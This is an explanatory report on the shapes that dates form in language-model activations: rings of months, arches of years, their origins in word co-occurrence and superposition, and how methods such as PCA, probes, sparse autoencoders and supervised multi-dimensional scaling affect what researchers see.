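# How the geometry of representations in language models depends on the task and the probe

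## What is the geometry of a representation?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a text, it represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that marks a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The points for related concepts often form a recognisable shape. For example, the months may lie on a ring, with December next to January, and the years of a century may lie in order along a curve. The geometry of a representation consists of the distances between the points, the directions in which they differ and their overall shape.

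Researchers study these shapes hoping to learn how a model gets from a question to an answer, such as which month comes four months after August. The same dates can form a ring in one published experiment and separate clumps in another. Some of this variation comes from the question the model had to answer, some from where in the model the researchers looked, and some from their method. Researchers have not settled how much of the shape belongs to the model itself.

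### From a text to a cloud of points

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The models in this report are transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

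Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. In the simplified form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, the vector h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update.

After any layer, the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a transformer as a set of these streams side by side, one for each token position. An activation is the value of the stream at one layer and one token position, so a model with 32 layers produces 640 activations for a prompt of 20 tokens.

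The individual numbers in a residual stream activation mean little. The coordinate axes matter inside an MLP, because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, but Barez and colleagues point out that nothing singles out particular axes in the residual stream. One could therefore rotate the whole space and adjust the model's weights to match without changing the computation. Such a rotation changes the coordinates but preserves distances and angles, which is a good reason to study shapes rather than raw coordinates.

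Seeing the shape of a representation requires many points, and therefore many prompts. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) built their prompts from templates in which three people each do something on some date, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The oldest is". They varied the names, actions and dates, ran every prompt through the model and recorded the activation at the last token of the date. This produced a cloud of points, one per prompt, each labeled with its date.

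Researchers often reduce the cloud to centroids. A centroid is the mean of all the activations for one concept value, so prompts about the twelve months give twelve centroids. Averaging keeps what the August prompts have in common and reduces the effect of the names and actions that differed between them. It also discards how widely the activations spread around each centroid. Twelve centroids on a ring could come from tight clusters or from broad ones that overlap their neighbours, and researchers need the full cloud to distinguish the two cases.

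### What an activation can depend on

Most of these models process text from left to right. Their designers block attention to later positions, which is called causal masking, because training a model to predict the next token would be pointless if it could already see that token. In the notation of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), the attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer) at position i take in only positions j ≤ i, while the MLP works on position i alone. The second layer takes in first-layer activations from position i and earlier, which depend only on the text up to i, and the same holds at every layer above. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel between layers and positions, so later text has no other route to position i.

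An activation therefore depends only on its own token and the text before it. Suppose two prompts mention someone born on the 10th of March, but one ends with "The oldest is" and the other with "The only person born in spring is". If the text up to "March" is the same, the activation at "March" is the same at every layer, up to rounding error. The question can affect activations only at later tokens, especially the last prompt token, where the model uses the whole prompt to prepare its answer. To affect the activation at the date, the question would have to come before it. A claim that the task changes how the model represents months is hard to interpret without knowing which token the researchers examined and what text came before it.

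### Lines, circles and clusters

Tiblias and colleagues sort arrangements into three kinds. A linear arrangement has the values in order from one end to the other. A cyclic one also has them in order, but the last value leads back to the first. A clustered one has the values in separate groups, with no order among the groups.

The difference is easy to calculate for months. Suppose the months are numbered from y = 0/12 for January to y = 11/12 for December, and the gap is the difference between two months' numbers. On a straight line, the distance between two months is the gap. On a circle of radius 1, where a full turn is a year, the straight-line (chord) distance is 2 sin(π × shorter gap), where the shorter gap is the smaller of the gap and 1 minus the gap. For season clusters, with December to February as winter and so on, we can set the distance to 0 within a season and 1 between seasons.

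| Pair of months | On a line | On a unit circle | In season clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| December and January | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0 |
| January and July | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1 |
| February and March | 0.08 | 0.52 | 1 |

On the line, December and January are the two months furthest apart. On the circle, they are neighbours, and July is opposite January. February and March are exactly as close on the circle as December and January, but they belong to different season clusters. Distances are comparable only within a column, because each shape has its own scale.

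The choice of denominator matters on a circle. Dividing by 11 would also spread the months evenly from 0 to 1, which works on a line, but on a circle December's value of 1 would be a full turn from January's 0, putting both months at the same point.

A linear arrangement can be curved, as long as its ends do not meet. Tiblias and colleagues also test semicircles, where the distance between two points is 2 sin(π/2 × gap). On a semicircle, December and January are 1.98 apart and January and July are 1.41 apart, so the ends of the year are still the most distant pair. Clusters can need more than two dimensions. If the four seasons are all equally far from one another, they form the corners of a tetrahedron, which takes three dimensions.

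Real activations never match such a template exactly. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a looser standard. It defines a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as an interval for years, a circle for dates, or a discrete set for categories. It then assumes that each value corresponds to one direction in activation space and that nearby values correspond to nearby directions. If so, the activations for dates lie on a closed loop, which may stretch and bend. Researchers call a smooth curve or surface of this sort a manifold. So "the months form a circle", taken strictly, is a stronger claim than "the months are cyclic", because it concerns all 66 distances between pairs of months and not just their order and closure.

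### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the work on these shapes responds to an older and simpler idea, the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims. One is that every feature, meaning anything about the text that the model represents, lies along a single direction in activation space. The other is that an activation is a sparse sum of such features:

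h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here each φ is a fixed direction, such as one for "this text is in Arabic", and each α is the strength of that feature in the current text. "Sparse" means that nearly all the α's are zero at any one time. A further conjecture, called superposition, is that sparsity lets a model store more features than its activations have dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, but the features interfere only slightly if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are present at once.

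Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says linear features are the best description of all concepts, from a weak version, which says they suit only some. They find good support for the weak version, since simple linear methods can detect and change a wide range of concepts. But they also list counterexamples, which lead them to call the hypothesis a useful approximation rather than a universal law.

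A circle is a counterexample of a particular kind. Put each month at the angle 2πy and let it contribute

cos(2πy) · u + sin(2πy) · v

to the activation, where u and v are two fixed, perpendicular directions. All twelve months then lie in the plane that u and v span. A plane is a linear subspace, so a linear projection can pick it out, and in this sense the circle is perfectly linear. But one direction is not enough. Along u alone, January is at 1, July is at −1, and February and December share the value 0.87. Tilting the axis a little pulls February and December apart, but it leaves the two halves of the year interleaved like shuffled cards. The word "linear" thus does two jobs in this literature. Months on a circle are not in a linear arrangement, though they do lie in a linear subspace.

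The original hypothesis could still hold if u and v were just two ordinary one-dimensional features that tend to appear together. To test for this, Engels and colleagues define when a feature reduces to smaller ones. It reduces if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two parts that are statistically independent, like the latitude and longitude of a place, or that never occur together, like different breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates are far from independent, because when the coordinate along u is 0, the coordinate along v must be 1 or −1, and they occur together, because both are nonzero at most points on the circle. Since real data satisfy neither condition exactly, Engels and colleagues measure how close a set of activations comes to each.

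They dispute only the claim that each feature has a single direction, and they keep the sparse sum but replace single directions with small subspaces. Modell and colleagues write each term of the sum as a strength multiplied by a unit vector that can move within the feature's subspace. For months, the strength represents how strongly any month is present, and the vector's position represents which month it is. The original hypothesis is the special case in which the vector is fixed.

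### Tools for finding and testing a shape

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Most published pictures of model geometry plot the first two or three of these directions. The method uses no labels, and a concept that accounts for little of the variation may not show up in the picture.

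Unlike PCA, a probe needs labels. It is a small model that learns to predict a known quantity, such as the month, from activations. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the activation by learned weights and adds a constant. If it succeeds on activations it was not trained on, the information can be extracted from them, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, the language model itself may not use it.

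A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of vectors, typically several times as many as the activation has dimensions, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of too many vectors. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and found groups in which the weekdays or the months form a ring.

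None of these tools changes the model's activations while it runs. To find out whether a structure affects the output, researchers intervene, meaning they deliberately change an activation and see whether the output changes.

In an ablation, a researcher removes part of a model's internal activity, for example by subtracting the part of an activation that lies along one direction, or by replacing a whole component's output with zero or its average. If the model's answers get worse, the removed part contributed to them. If they do not, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

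In patching, a researcher copies all or part of an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. For example, the researcher might copy the month-related part of an activation from a prompt about August into the same place in a prompt about March. If the model then answers as though the question were about August, the copied part carried month information that the model uses.

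Steering adds a vector to an activation to push it towards a target. The vector is often the difference between two averages, such as the August centroid minus the March centroid, and the researcher chooses how large the push is. A successful push is evidence that the vector influences the model, but it can shift several features at once, so Barez and colleagues caution against treating it as an explanation of the mechanism.

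### The choices behind a geometric claim

To check a claim that the months form a circle in a language model, another researcher needs to know, among other things, the model, the layer and the token position. Each layer adds its own updates, so the same token occupies a different point after each of them. Engels and colleagues show their rings at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early language model, while Modell and colleagues plot theirs at layer 8 of a larger model, Mistral 7B. Tiblias and colleagues measure at three token positions: the end of the date, the end of the prompt and the answer itself.

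Prompts also differ considerably between studies. In one of their examples, Modell and colleagues gave bare strings such as "1st January" to a text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. Such strings are very different from a story about three people and a bus. A cloud of points can reflect only what varied between the prompts. The labels then limit which shapes a researcher can test. The 10th of March can be labelled as a number between 0 and 1 or as a day in spring, and a researcher whose labels record only the season cannot use them to test whether the days within it are in order.

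A projection can be correct and still hide part of a representation's shape. The month ring in Mistral 7B looks roughly circular when projected onto its first two principal components. Modell and colleagues added the third component and found that the ring also weaves up and down along it.

The last choice is the measure of distance. On the unit circle, December and January are 0.52 apart both in a straight line and along the curve, but January and July are 2.00 apart in a straight line and 3.14 along the curve. Many studies instead use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors measured from the origin. It ignores the vectors' lengths and depends on where the origin is. If the ring is centred on the origin, January and July have a cosine similarity of −1, the lowest possible. If all month tokens also share a component of length 3 perpendicular to the ring, the distances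 between months stay the same, but the cosine similarity of January and July rises to 0.8. A reported similarity between two months is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state whether they subtracted the overall mean first.

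## Which shapes have been found for days, months and years, and where do they come from?

Engels and colleagues found the best-known rings while searching for any concept whose representation needs more than one direction. They looked for traces of such representations in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders.

Suppose a model stores the weekday as a point on a circle. An autoencoder could rebuild every point from two dictionary vectors, one for each axis of the plane, but it would need both nearly every time, which its training penalises. It does better to learn many vectors that each point at a different part of the circle, with neighbouring vectors pointing in similar directions. In the simpler of their two clustering methods, Engels and colleagues therefore linked every pair of dictionary vectors whose cosine similarity passed a threshold, and treated each connected group as a candidate.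 They then rebuilt the activations from one group's vectors alone and ran PCA on the result.

Researchers have found rings of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small, and rings of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. The ring usually appears in the second and third principal components, because the first tracks how strongly the feature is present. The whole shape is closer to a cone, with weak activations near the tip and strong ones at the rim.

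To rank the groups without judging plots by eye, they turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between two perpendicular coordinates (how far knowing one narrows down the other), at the rotation that minimizes it. It is zero for a round, bell-shaped cloud and high for a ring. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that a thin straight band across the plane can contain. If two features never occur together, the points lie on two separate axes, and a band along one axis contains all the points on that axis. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

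Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. A different way of combining the two scores moved the months down to 105th. Engels and colleagues had already picked out these three groups by eye, so the ranking is mainly a check that the scores work on known cases. They could not say why they found so few other interpretable groups.

Neither score depends on whether a curve closes. Like those of a circle, the two coordinates of an arch depend on each other at every rotation, so an arch can pass as easily as a circle. The scores support the claim that years need more than one direction, but not the claim that 1999 is next to 1900.

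### The twentieth century as a circle, a curve and a line

A ring suits days and months, which repeat. Years do not, and other researchers have described them differently.

Modell and colleagues took the same GPT-2 small activations for the years 1900 to 1999, scaled each to length 1 and kept three principal components instead of two. The points that had looked like a ring now formed a curve that bends through all three dimensions. To check the order of the points along the curve, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured its distance along the links from the average activation for 1900. Sorting the points by this distance almost reproduced calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

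Recent years lay further apart along the curve than earlier ones, so the distance between two years was not proportional to the number of years between them. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. Distances along the curve were almost exactly proportional to differences on this new scale, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the ten years from 1989 to 1999 take up 4.6 times as much of the curve as the ten years from 1900 to 1910. They chose the formula after even spacing had failed and fitted it to one set of activations from one model, so the evidence that recent years are stretched is stronger than the evidence for the exact logarithm.

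An earlier and much-cited result is that models represent time along a line. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of things with known dates or locations through Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then used ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, to fit linear probes that predict the date, or the latitude and longitude, from the activation at the last token of each name. The probes worked, which shows that some direction in activation space tracks the date, but the activations could also vary along other directions.

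Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, went back to these data with a more flexible probe. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. The new one also learns the target: it finds the smooth function of the year that a weighted sum of the activation predicts best, then the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The data were the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the model was Llama 2 7B. The best-predicted function was almost exactly the year itself, just as the earlier work would suggest. But a linear readout could also predict several other functions, and after a rotation five of these roughly separated the decades. (The separation was loose. On new data, the probe accounted for between 34% and 44% of the variance in each of the five.)

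This would be impossible if the activations varied only along a straight line, because every weighted sum would then be the year times a constant plus another constant, and none could be high for the 1970s and low both before and after. So the dates lie on a curve, and one coordinate of that curve is nearly the year. "Line" described what a probe could read out, and "circle" described a projection onto two components.

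Michael Hanna and others, cited by Engels and colleagues, also found a U-shape for the numbers from 0 to 100 in one particular kind of prompt. Those numbers cover the last two digits of a year. A U, an arch and a ring seen from a poor angle can be hard to tell apart, and a simple property of text produces all three.

### How often two months appear together

Rings of months turn up in models with different designs and training, which suggests that the cause lies in the text they learn from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced the rings to co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear near each other. They counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia and gave closer pairs more weight. Let P(i,j) be the probability of the pair i and j, and P(i)P(j) the probability if the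 two words were independent. Their measure is

M(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)].

It is 0 when two words appear together as often as they would by chance, 1 when they appear together three times as often, and never more than 2. It is also very close to a standard measure called pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

For two months, M depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same value as July and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, meaning that M stays the same if both months move forward by the same amount. The value falls roughly exponentially as the interval widens to half a year.

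The step from counts to shapes is easiest to follow in word embedding models such as word2vec, which are older and much simpler than transformers. These models give every word one fixed vector and learn only from co-occurrence. Earlier work had shown that their training comes close to solving an algebra problem, in which the vectors are chosen so that the inner product of words i and j matches M(i,j). The solution uses the eigenvectors of the matrix M. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per word, that the matrix simply multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so patterns with large eigenvalues affect the shape most.

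### From cyclic gaps to a circle

A toy version with twelve months shows where the circle comes from. Number the months from j = 0 for January to j = 11 for December. Let the matrix entry be 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for adjacent months, including December and January, and 0 for all other pairs. When this matrix acts on a pattern v, the new value for month j is

v(j) + 0.5 × [v(j−1) + v(j+1)].

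Now try a wave that completes k cycles in a year, v(j) = cos(2πkj/12). Because cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b, the two neighbours add up to 2 cos(2πk/12) × v(j), and the new value is

[1 + cos(2πk/12)] × v(j).

The wave comes back unchanged apart from a constant factor, so it is an eigenvector, and the factor in square brackets is its eigenvalue. The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, which is why the patterns come in pairs. (With k = 0 the wave is flat, with eigenvalue 2. It gives every month the same coordinate, so it disappears when PCA subtracts the mean.)

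| Cycles per year (k) | Eigenvalue | Share of variance held by the pair | Months in the plane of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 37% | One circle, in calendar order |
| 2 | 1.50 | 30% | Two laps, so January and July coincide |
| 3 | 1.00 | 20% | Three laps, so January, May and September coincide |
| 4 | 0.50 | 10% | Four laps, so every third month coincides |

The first pair has one cycle per year. If we plot its cosine on one axis and its sine on the other, month j is at the angle 2πj/12, so the twelve months form a circle.

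In the toy example, that pair of components explains only slightly more variance than the next pair, and the full arrangement does not resemble a circle. Any two non-adjacent months have an inner product of 0, so they are 1.41 apart whether the gap is two months or six. The circle is only the largest pattern in the arrangement, and a plot of two components leaves out 63% of the variance.

Real co-occurrence fades more gradually, which strengthens slow waves relative to fast ones. In the formula that Karkada and colleagues derived for an exponential decline, the second eigenvalue approaches a quarter of the first as the decline becomes slower. Any matrix whose entries depend only on the cyclic gap has these same waves as eigenvectors, whatever the weights, which determine only which wave comes first. With a neighbour weight of −0.5 instead of 0.5, the fastest wave would come first and no ring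 would be visible.

For real months, the diagonal entries of M, which pair each month with itself, also do not fit the exponential curve. This is harmless because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and preserves their order.

The theory also predicts that the third principal component is a wave with two cycles per year, so a ring in three dimensions should rise and fall twice per lap, like the edge of a saddle. This fits the weave that Modell and colleagues found in Mistral 7B's month ring, which had looked like a distortion. Karkada and colleagues saw the saddle in their own embeddings and named it the calendar Pringle.

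For a transformer, they used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activation at the last token, which is the month. The months again formed a ring that closely matched the calculated one.

### From a timeline to an arch

Now let the twelve items be successive years. Each year still has the weight 0.5 with its neighbours, but the first and last years are no longer adjacent. The eigenvectors become

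v(j) = sin(πkj/13), for years j = 1 to 12.

The same trigonometric step as before proves it. This sine is zero at j = 0 and j = 13, just outside the range, so the missing neighbours of the first and last years contribute nothing. The eigenvalues are 1 + cos(πk/13), or 1.97, 1.89 and 1.75 for the first three. Here k is now the number of half-waves, because a pattern on an open interval does not have to return to where it started.

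The pattern with one half-wave is low at both ends and high in the middle, and the pattern with two is positive in the early years and negative in the late ones. Plotting them against each other gives a horseshoe. Apart from a scale factor on each axis, year 1 lies at (0.24, 0.46), years 6 and 7 at (0.99, ±0.24) and year 12 at (0.24, −0.46). The ends curl inwards, so that the first and last years are less than half as far apart as the third and the tenth. PCA subtracts the mean first, which changes the one-half-wave pattern but not the other, and the points still form a horseshoe.

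Statisticians have long known this as the horseshoe effect, and it has led people in other fields to mistake a sequence for a cycle. It occurs because similarity fades with distance and then levels off. On a straight line, the distance between two years would keep growing with the gap between them. In the toy example it stops growing at 1.41, so the curve through the points must keep bending into new dimensions. The bend is real, in that the vectors do not lie on a line, but time alone is enough to produce it, and it does not imply that the first and last years are similar.

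When similarity fades slowly, the ends stop curling in and the shape becomes an arch. Let x run from −1 for the earliest year to 1 for the latest. In the formulas of Karkada and colleagues, in the limit of a very slow exponential decline, the first component is proportional to s = sin(πx/2), which rises from the earliest year to the latest. The second is proportional to cos(πx), which separates the middle of the period from both ends. Since cos(πx) = 1 − 2s², the points lie on a parabola. The Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 and the activations in Gemma 2 2B both form open loops of this general kind.

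This also explains how a linear probe can succeed on a curved arrangement. If the years are evenly spread along the parabola and there is no noise, the best weighted sum of its two coordinates predicts 98.6% of the variance in the year. For years evenly spread around a flat circle, it would predict 61%. High probe accuracy is therefore evidence against a flat circle, but it can hardly distinguish a parabola from a straight line. It also doesn't rule out a ring that bends into more dimensions, because the faster waves in those dimensions let a probe approximate a straight ramp by adding up sines. Karkada and colleagues prove that the best probe's error shrinks towards zero as the number of available components grows.

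Years fit the symmetry less well than months do. Exact translation symmetry would space them evenly along the curve, but in GPT-2 small the spacing is roughly logarithmic. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, which are the subject of a great many articles. Gemma 2 2B tokenizes each digit separately, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations despite being a century or more apart.

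### Removing the months' own statistics

If the ring came only from months appearing together, it should vanish once that information is gone. Karkada and colleagues tested this on their word embeddings. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months appear together. In the calculation itself, they set M to 0 for every pair of months, as if months met only by chance, and left the rest of the matrix alone. This is slightly gentler than deleting sentences, which would also have changed how often each month appears with every other word. With vectors of 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when computing the components, because of its other meaning as a verb.)

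Many words besides the names of months are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". "December" and "January" have similar representations because they appear with the same seasonal words, even if they never appear together. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that raises or lowers the frequency of every seasonal word. In their model, the largest eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so when there are many, changing the 144 entries for pairs of months has little effect on the leading eigenvectors.

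They checked this by building tiny embeddings from the twelve months and a few helper words, again with M set to 0 between months. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. When the helper words were the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, the months were in no clear order. This is good evidence that the circle comes from the vocabulary as a whole, but only for word embeddings. They did not retrain a transformer on altered text, so for language models the argument rests on how closely their shapes match the theory.

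### Correlated words in a limited space

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar conclusion from the theory of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The usual account does not predict rings because it treats the overlap between features as noise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had noticed that correlated features sometimes merge in a way that resembles PCA, but had no full theory of such cases.

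Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on lists that record which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. The network compresses each list into m numbers and then rebuilds it, with a final step that turns negative values into zero. When words are correlated, overlap between their representations can help the network rebuild the list. If "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" pushes the reconstruction towards including "Christmas", which is usually correct. If all twelve months are present, their effects nearly cancel. With m = 1,000, the months formed a ring, and seasonal words pointed towards the months they occur with.

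Whether the ring appeared depended on m, the number of dimensions available to the network. In a cleaner experiment with twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when m was below 6. Between 6 and 10, it arranged them in pairs of opposite directions and relied on its final step to remove the overlap. At m = 12, every feature had its own perpendicular direction, and the arrangement no longer reflected the cycle. In the text data, the months lost their order as m grew, while the Roman numerals from one to ten kept theirs up to larger values of m.

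The two accounts differ on whether the ring survives extra dimensions. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues it does, because training pushes inner products to match the co-occurrence statistics. An autoencoder is trained to rebuild its input, and with enough dimensions it can do so perfectly using perpendicular vectors instead of a ring. A language model is trained to predict text, which matches neither objective exactly, so it is uncertain whether its rings depend on a shortage of dimensions.

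### A default layout

The statistical account explains a default layout well. Without reference to any task, it predicts which concepts close into a loop and which stay open, and it explains why the slowest wave dominates and why the same shapes recur in models that share little besides human text. GPT-2 small fits this account. It has the rings, but when Engels and colleagues gave it questions such as "Two days from Monday is", it answered 8 of 49 correctly, and 10 of 144 for months, both close to chance. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggest that those models do compute with their circles, but we could not have predicted from co-occurrence alone which models would.

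Circles can also form because a network needs them for a computation, even when nothing co-occurs in its inputs more often than chance. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so the inputs had no correlations, but the network still arranged the numbers in circles because it needed their sines and cosines to do the sum. Keeping only the directions that carry these values lowered accuracy from 100% to 94%, while removing just those directions lowered it to 3%. Similarly, a network that learned the direction from one American city to another built a map of the cities. Prieto and colleagues call features value-coding if they represent a quantity the network computes with, and presence-coding if they register whether a word is there. Months in a language model could be both, because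 they follow a cycle in the text and being able to add them helps a model answer questions about dates. A ring of months therefore does not show by itself whether co-occurrence or arithmetic produced it.

A theory of fixed word vectors also leaves out the preceding text, which affects where "May" sits. When Karkada and colleagues gave a language model the month names alone, "May" sat away from the ring at every layer, presumably because "may" is also a verb. When the names followed "The month of the year is", "May" moved layer by layer into its place between April and June. Their theory predicts the ring but, as they acknowledge, does not yet explain this movement.

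## How much of the shape comes from the method used to find it?

Most of the rings and arches described so far came from PCA, which uses no labels. Other methods search for directions in which the activations match the labels. They can find structure that PCA misses, but they can also produce a circle from activations that contain none.

### Principal component analysis

PCA can miss a ring of months if other features of the prompts vary more than the months do. Twelve months spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have a variance of 0.5 along each of the circle's two axes. If the names and actions in the prompts produce three other directions with a variance of 1 each, the circle drops to the fourth and fifth components. A plot of the first two components then shows differences between names and actions but not between months, unless the researcher runs PCA on the centroid of each month.

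A PCA plot that shows the months in calendar order around a ring is good evidence that the representations reflect that order, because PCA isn't given the calendar. Twelve points can be arranged around a ring in about 20 million different orders (11!/2, counting mirror images as one), so calendar order is very unlikely to arise by chance, even if a researcher tries many pairs of components. The plot is weaker evidence that the months form a closed loop, because the horseshoe effect can bend a simple sequence into something that looks like a ring.

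### Methods that start from labels

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes points sorted into classes and finds the directions along which the class averages differ most, relative to the spread within each class. It does not use the order of the months, so swapping the labels "March" and "October" throughout would give exactly the same directions. LDA therefore does not test for order, but any order in its output must come from the activations. Its distances are harder to interpret, because it magnifies directions in which points within each class vary little.

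Partial least squares (PLS) finds the directions along which the activations vary most closely with a numerical label, so its results depend heavily on that label. Suppose the months lie on a flat circle and the label runs from 0 in January to nearly 1 in December. The best single direction then has April at one end and October at the other, with January and July together in the middle. PLS therefore cannot recover the circle using this label. Tiblias and colleagues note that PLS is limited to linear features unless the researcher transforms the label first.

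A circular probe predicts cos(2πy) and sin(2πy) instead of the label y, here the time of year. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the activation, and together they give a point on a plane. If the points for new activations fall in the right places, a linear readout can recover the time of year. The probe does not show whether a line or a set of clusters would have fitted as well.

The plane of the probe's weights can also differ from the plane in which the months lie. Suppose the month moves an activation by m along the direction (1, 0), and the person's name moves it by n along (1, 1). The activation is (m + n, n), and subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers m exactly. The probe's weights are therefore (1, −1), although the month direction is (1, 0). Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers often confuse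 the two because a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish capture, where an autoencoder rebuilds a ring from a few vectors that span its plane, from tiling, where it uses many vectors that each cover one stretch of the ring. They tested both on artificial data built from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The apparent structure of the same data changed with one training setting, the number of dictionary vectors the autoencoder could use at a time. Capture worked best with about four. With fewer, the shapes broke up across unrelated groups of vectors, and with more, many redundant vectors were active at every point.

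They then trained five types of autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. On average, reconstructing a curve took many more vectors than the curve has dimensions. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some vectors that were active for years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. PCA on such activations showed smooth curves. The results also depended on the type of autoencoder. For the days of the week, one type divided the space by angle and another divided it along straight boundaries.

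This may help explain why Engels and colleagues found so few interpretable groups when they searched by cosine similarity. If an autoencoder uses two perpendicular vectors for the axes of a ring, their cosine similarity is 0, and a search for similar directions will not link them. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping vectors, using the three vectors most relevant to each of the concepts days, colours and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to separate the concepts. Grouping vectors by how often one is active when another is active worked much better. So did an Ising model, borrowed from physics, which estimates whether two vectors tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. The test used only nine vectors, but it suggests that the earlier search could have missed many curves.

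### Supervised multi-dimensional scaling

Tiblias and colleagues used supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) to test and compare several shapes on the same activations. SMDS takes a label for each prompt and a shape the researcher chose in advance. The shape is a rule for how far apart two prompts should be. In the table, g is the absolute difference between their labels and L is the absolute difference between the logarithms of their labels.

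| Shape | Target distance between two prompts |
|---|---|
| Line | g |
| Logarithmic line | L |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πg/2) |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 2 sin(πL/2) |
| Circle | 2 sin(π × the smaller of g and 1 − g) |
| Discrete circle | the smaller of g and M + 1 − g, where M is the largest label |
| Clusters | 0 if the labels are equal, otherwise 1 |

The method first turns these distances into coordinates. It squares the distances, subtracts the row and column averages, adds back the overall average, and multiplies by −½. The result is a matrix of inner products between the ideal points, and its leading eigenvectors give the points' coordinates, as they did for words in the co-occurrence theory. For the circle, the ideal points are (cos 2πy, sin 2πy). For four clusters, they are the corners of a tetrahedron, which is why Tiblias and colleagues work in three dimensions.

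The next step is to find a linear map W from the activations to the ideal points. The aim is to minimise the loss

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations for two prompts, dᵢⱼ is their target distance and the sum covers all pairs. Minimising this directly is expensive, so SMDS instead uses ridge regression to predict the ideal coordinates. With the activations in the rows of X and the ideal points in the rows of T, both centred on their means, the solution is

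W = TᵀX(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹.

Here I is the identity matrix and α, set to 0.1, is a small penalty on large weights. For a circle, SMDS is therefore almost the same as a circular probe. It mainly adds a common score and a general method for other shapes.

That score comes from prompts that played no part in the fit. Their stress is

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

The stress S is 0 when the distances are perfect and 1 when every prompt is at the same point. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 3 means a stress of about 0.05, and a score of 7 means about 0.001.

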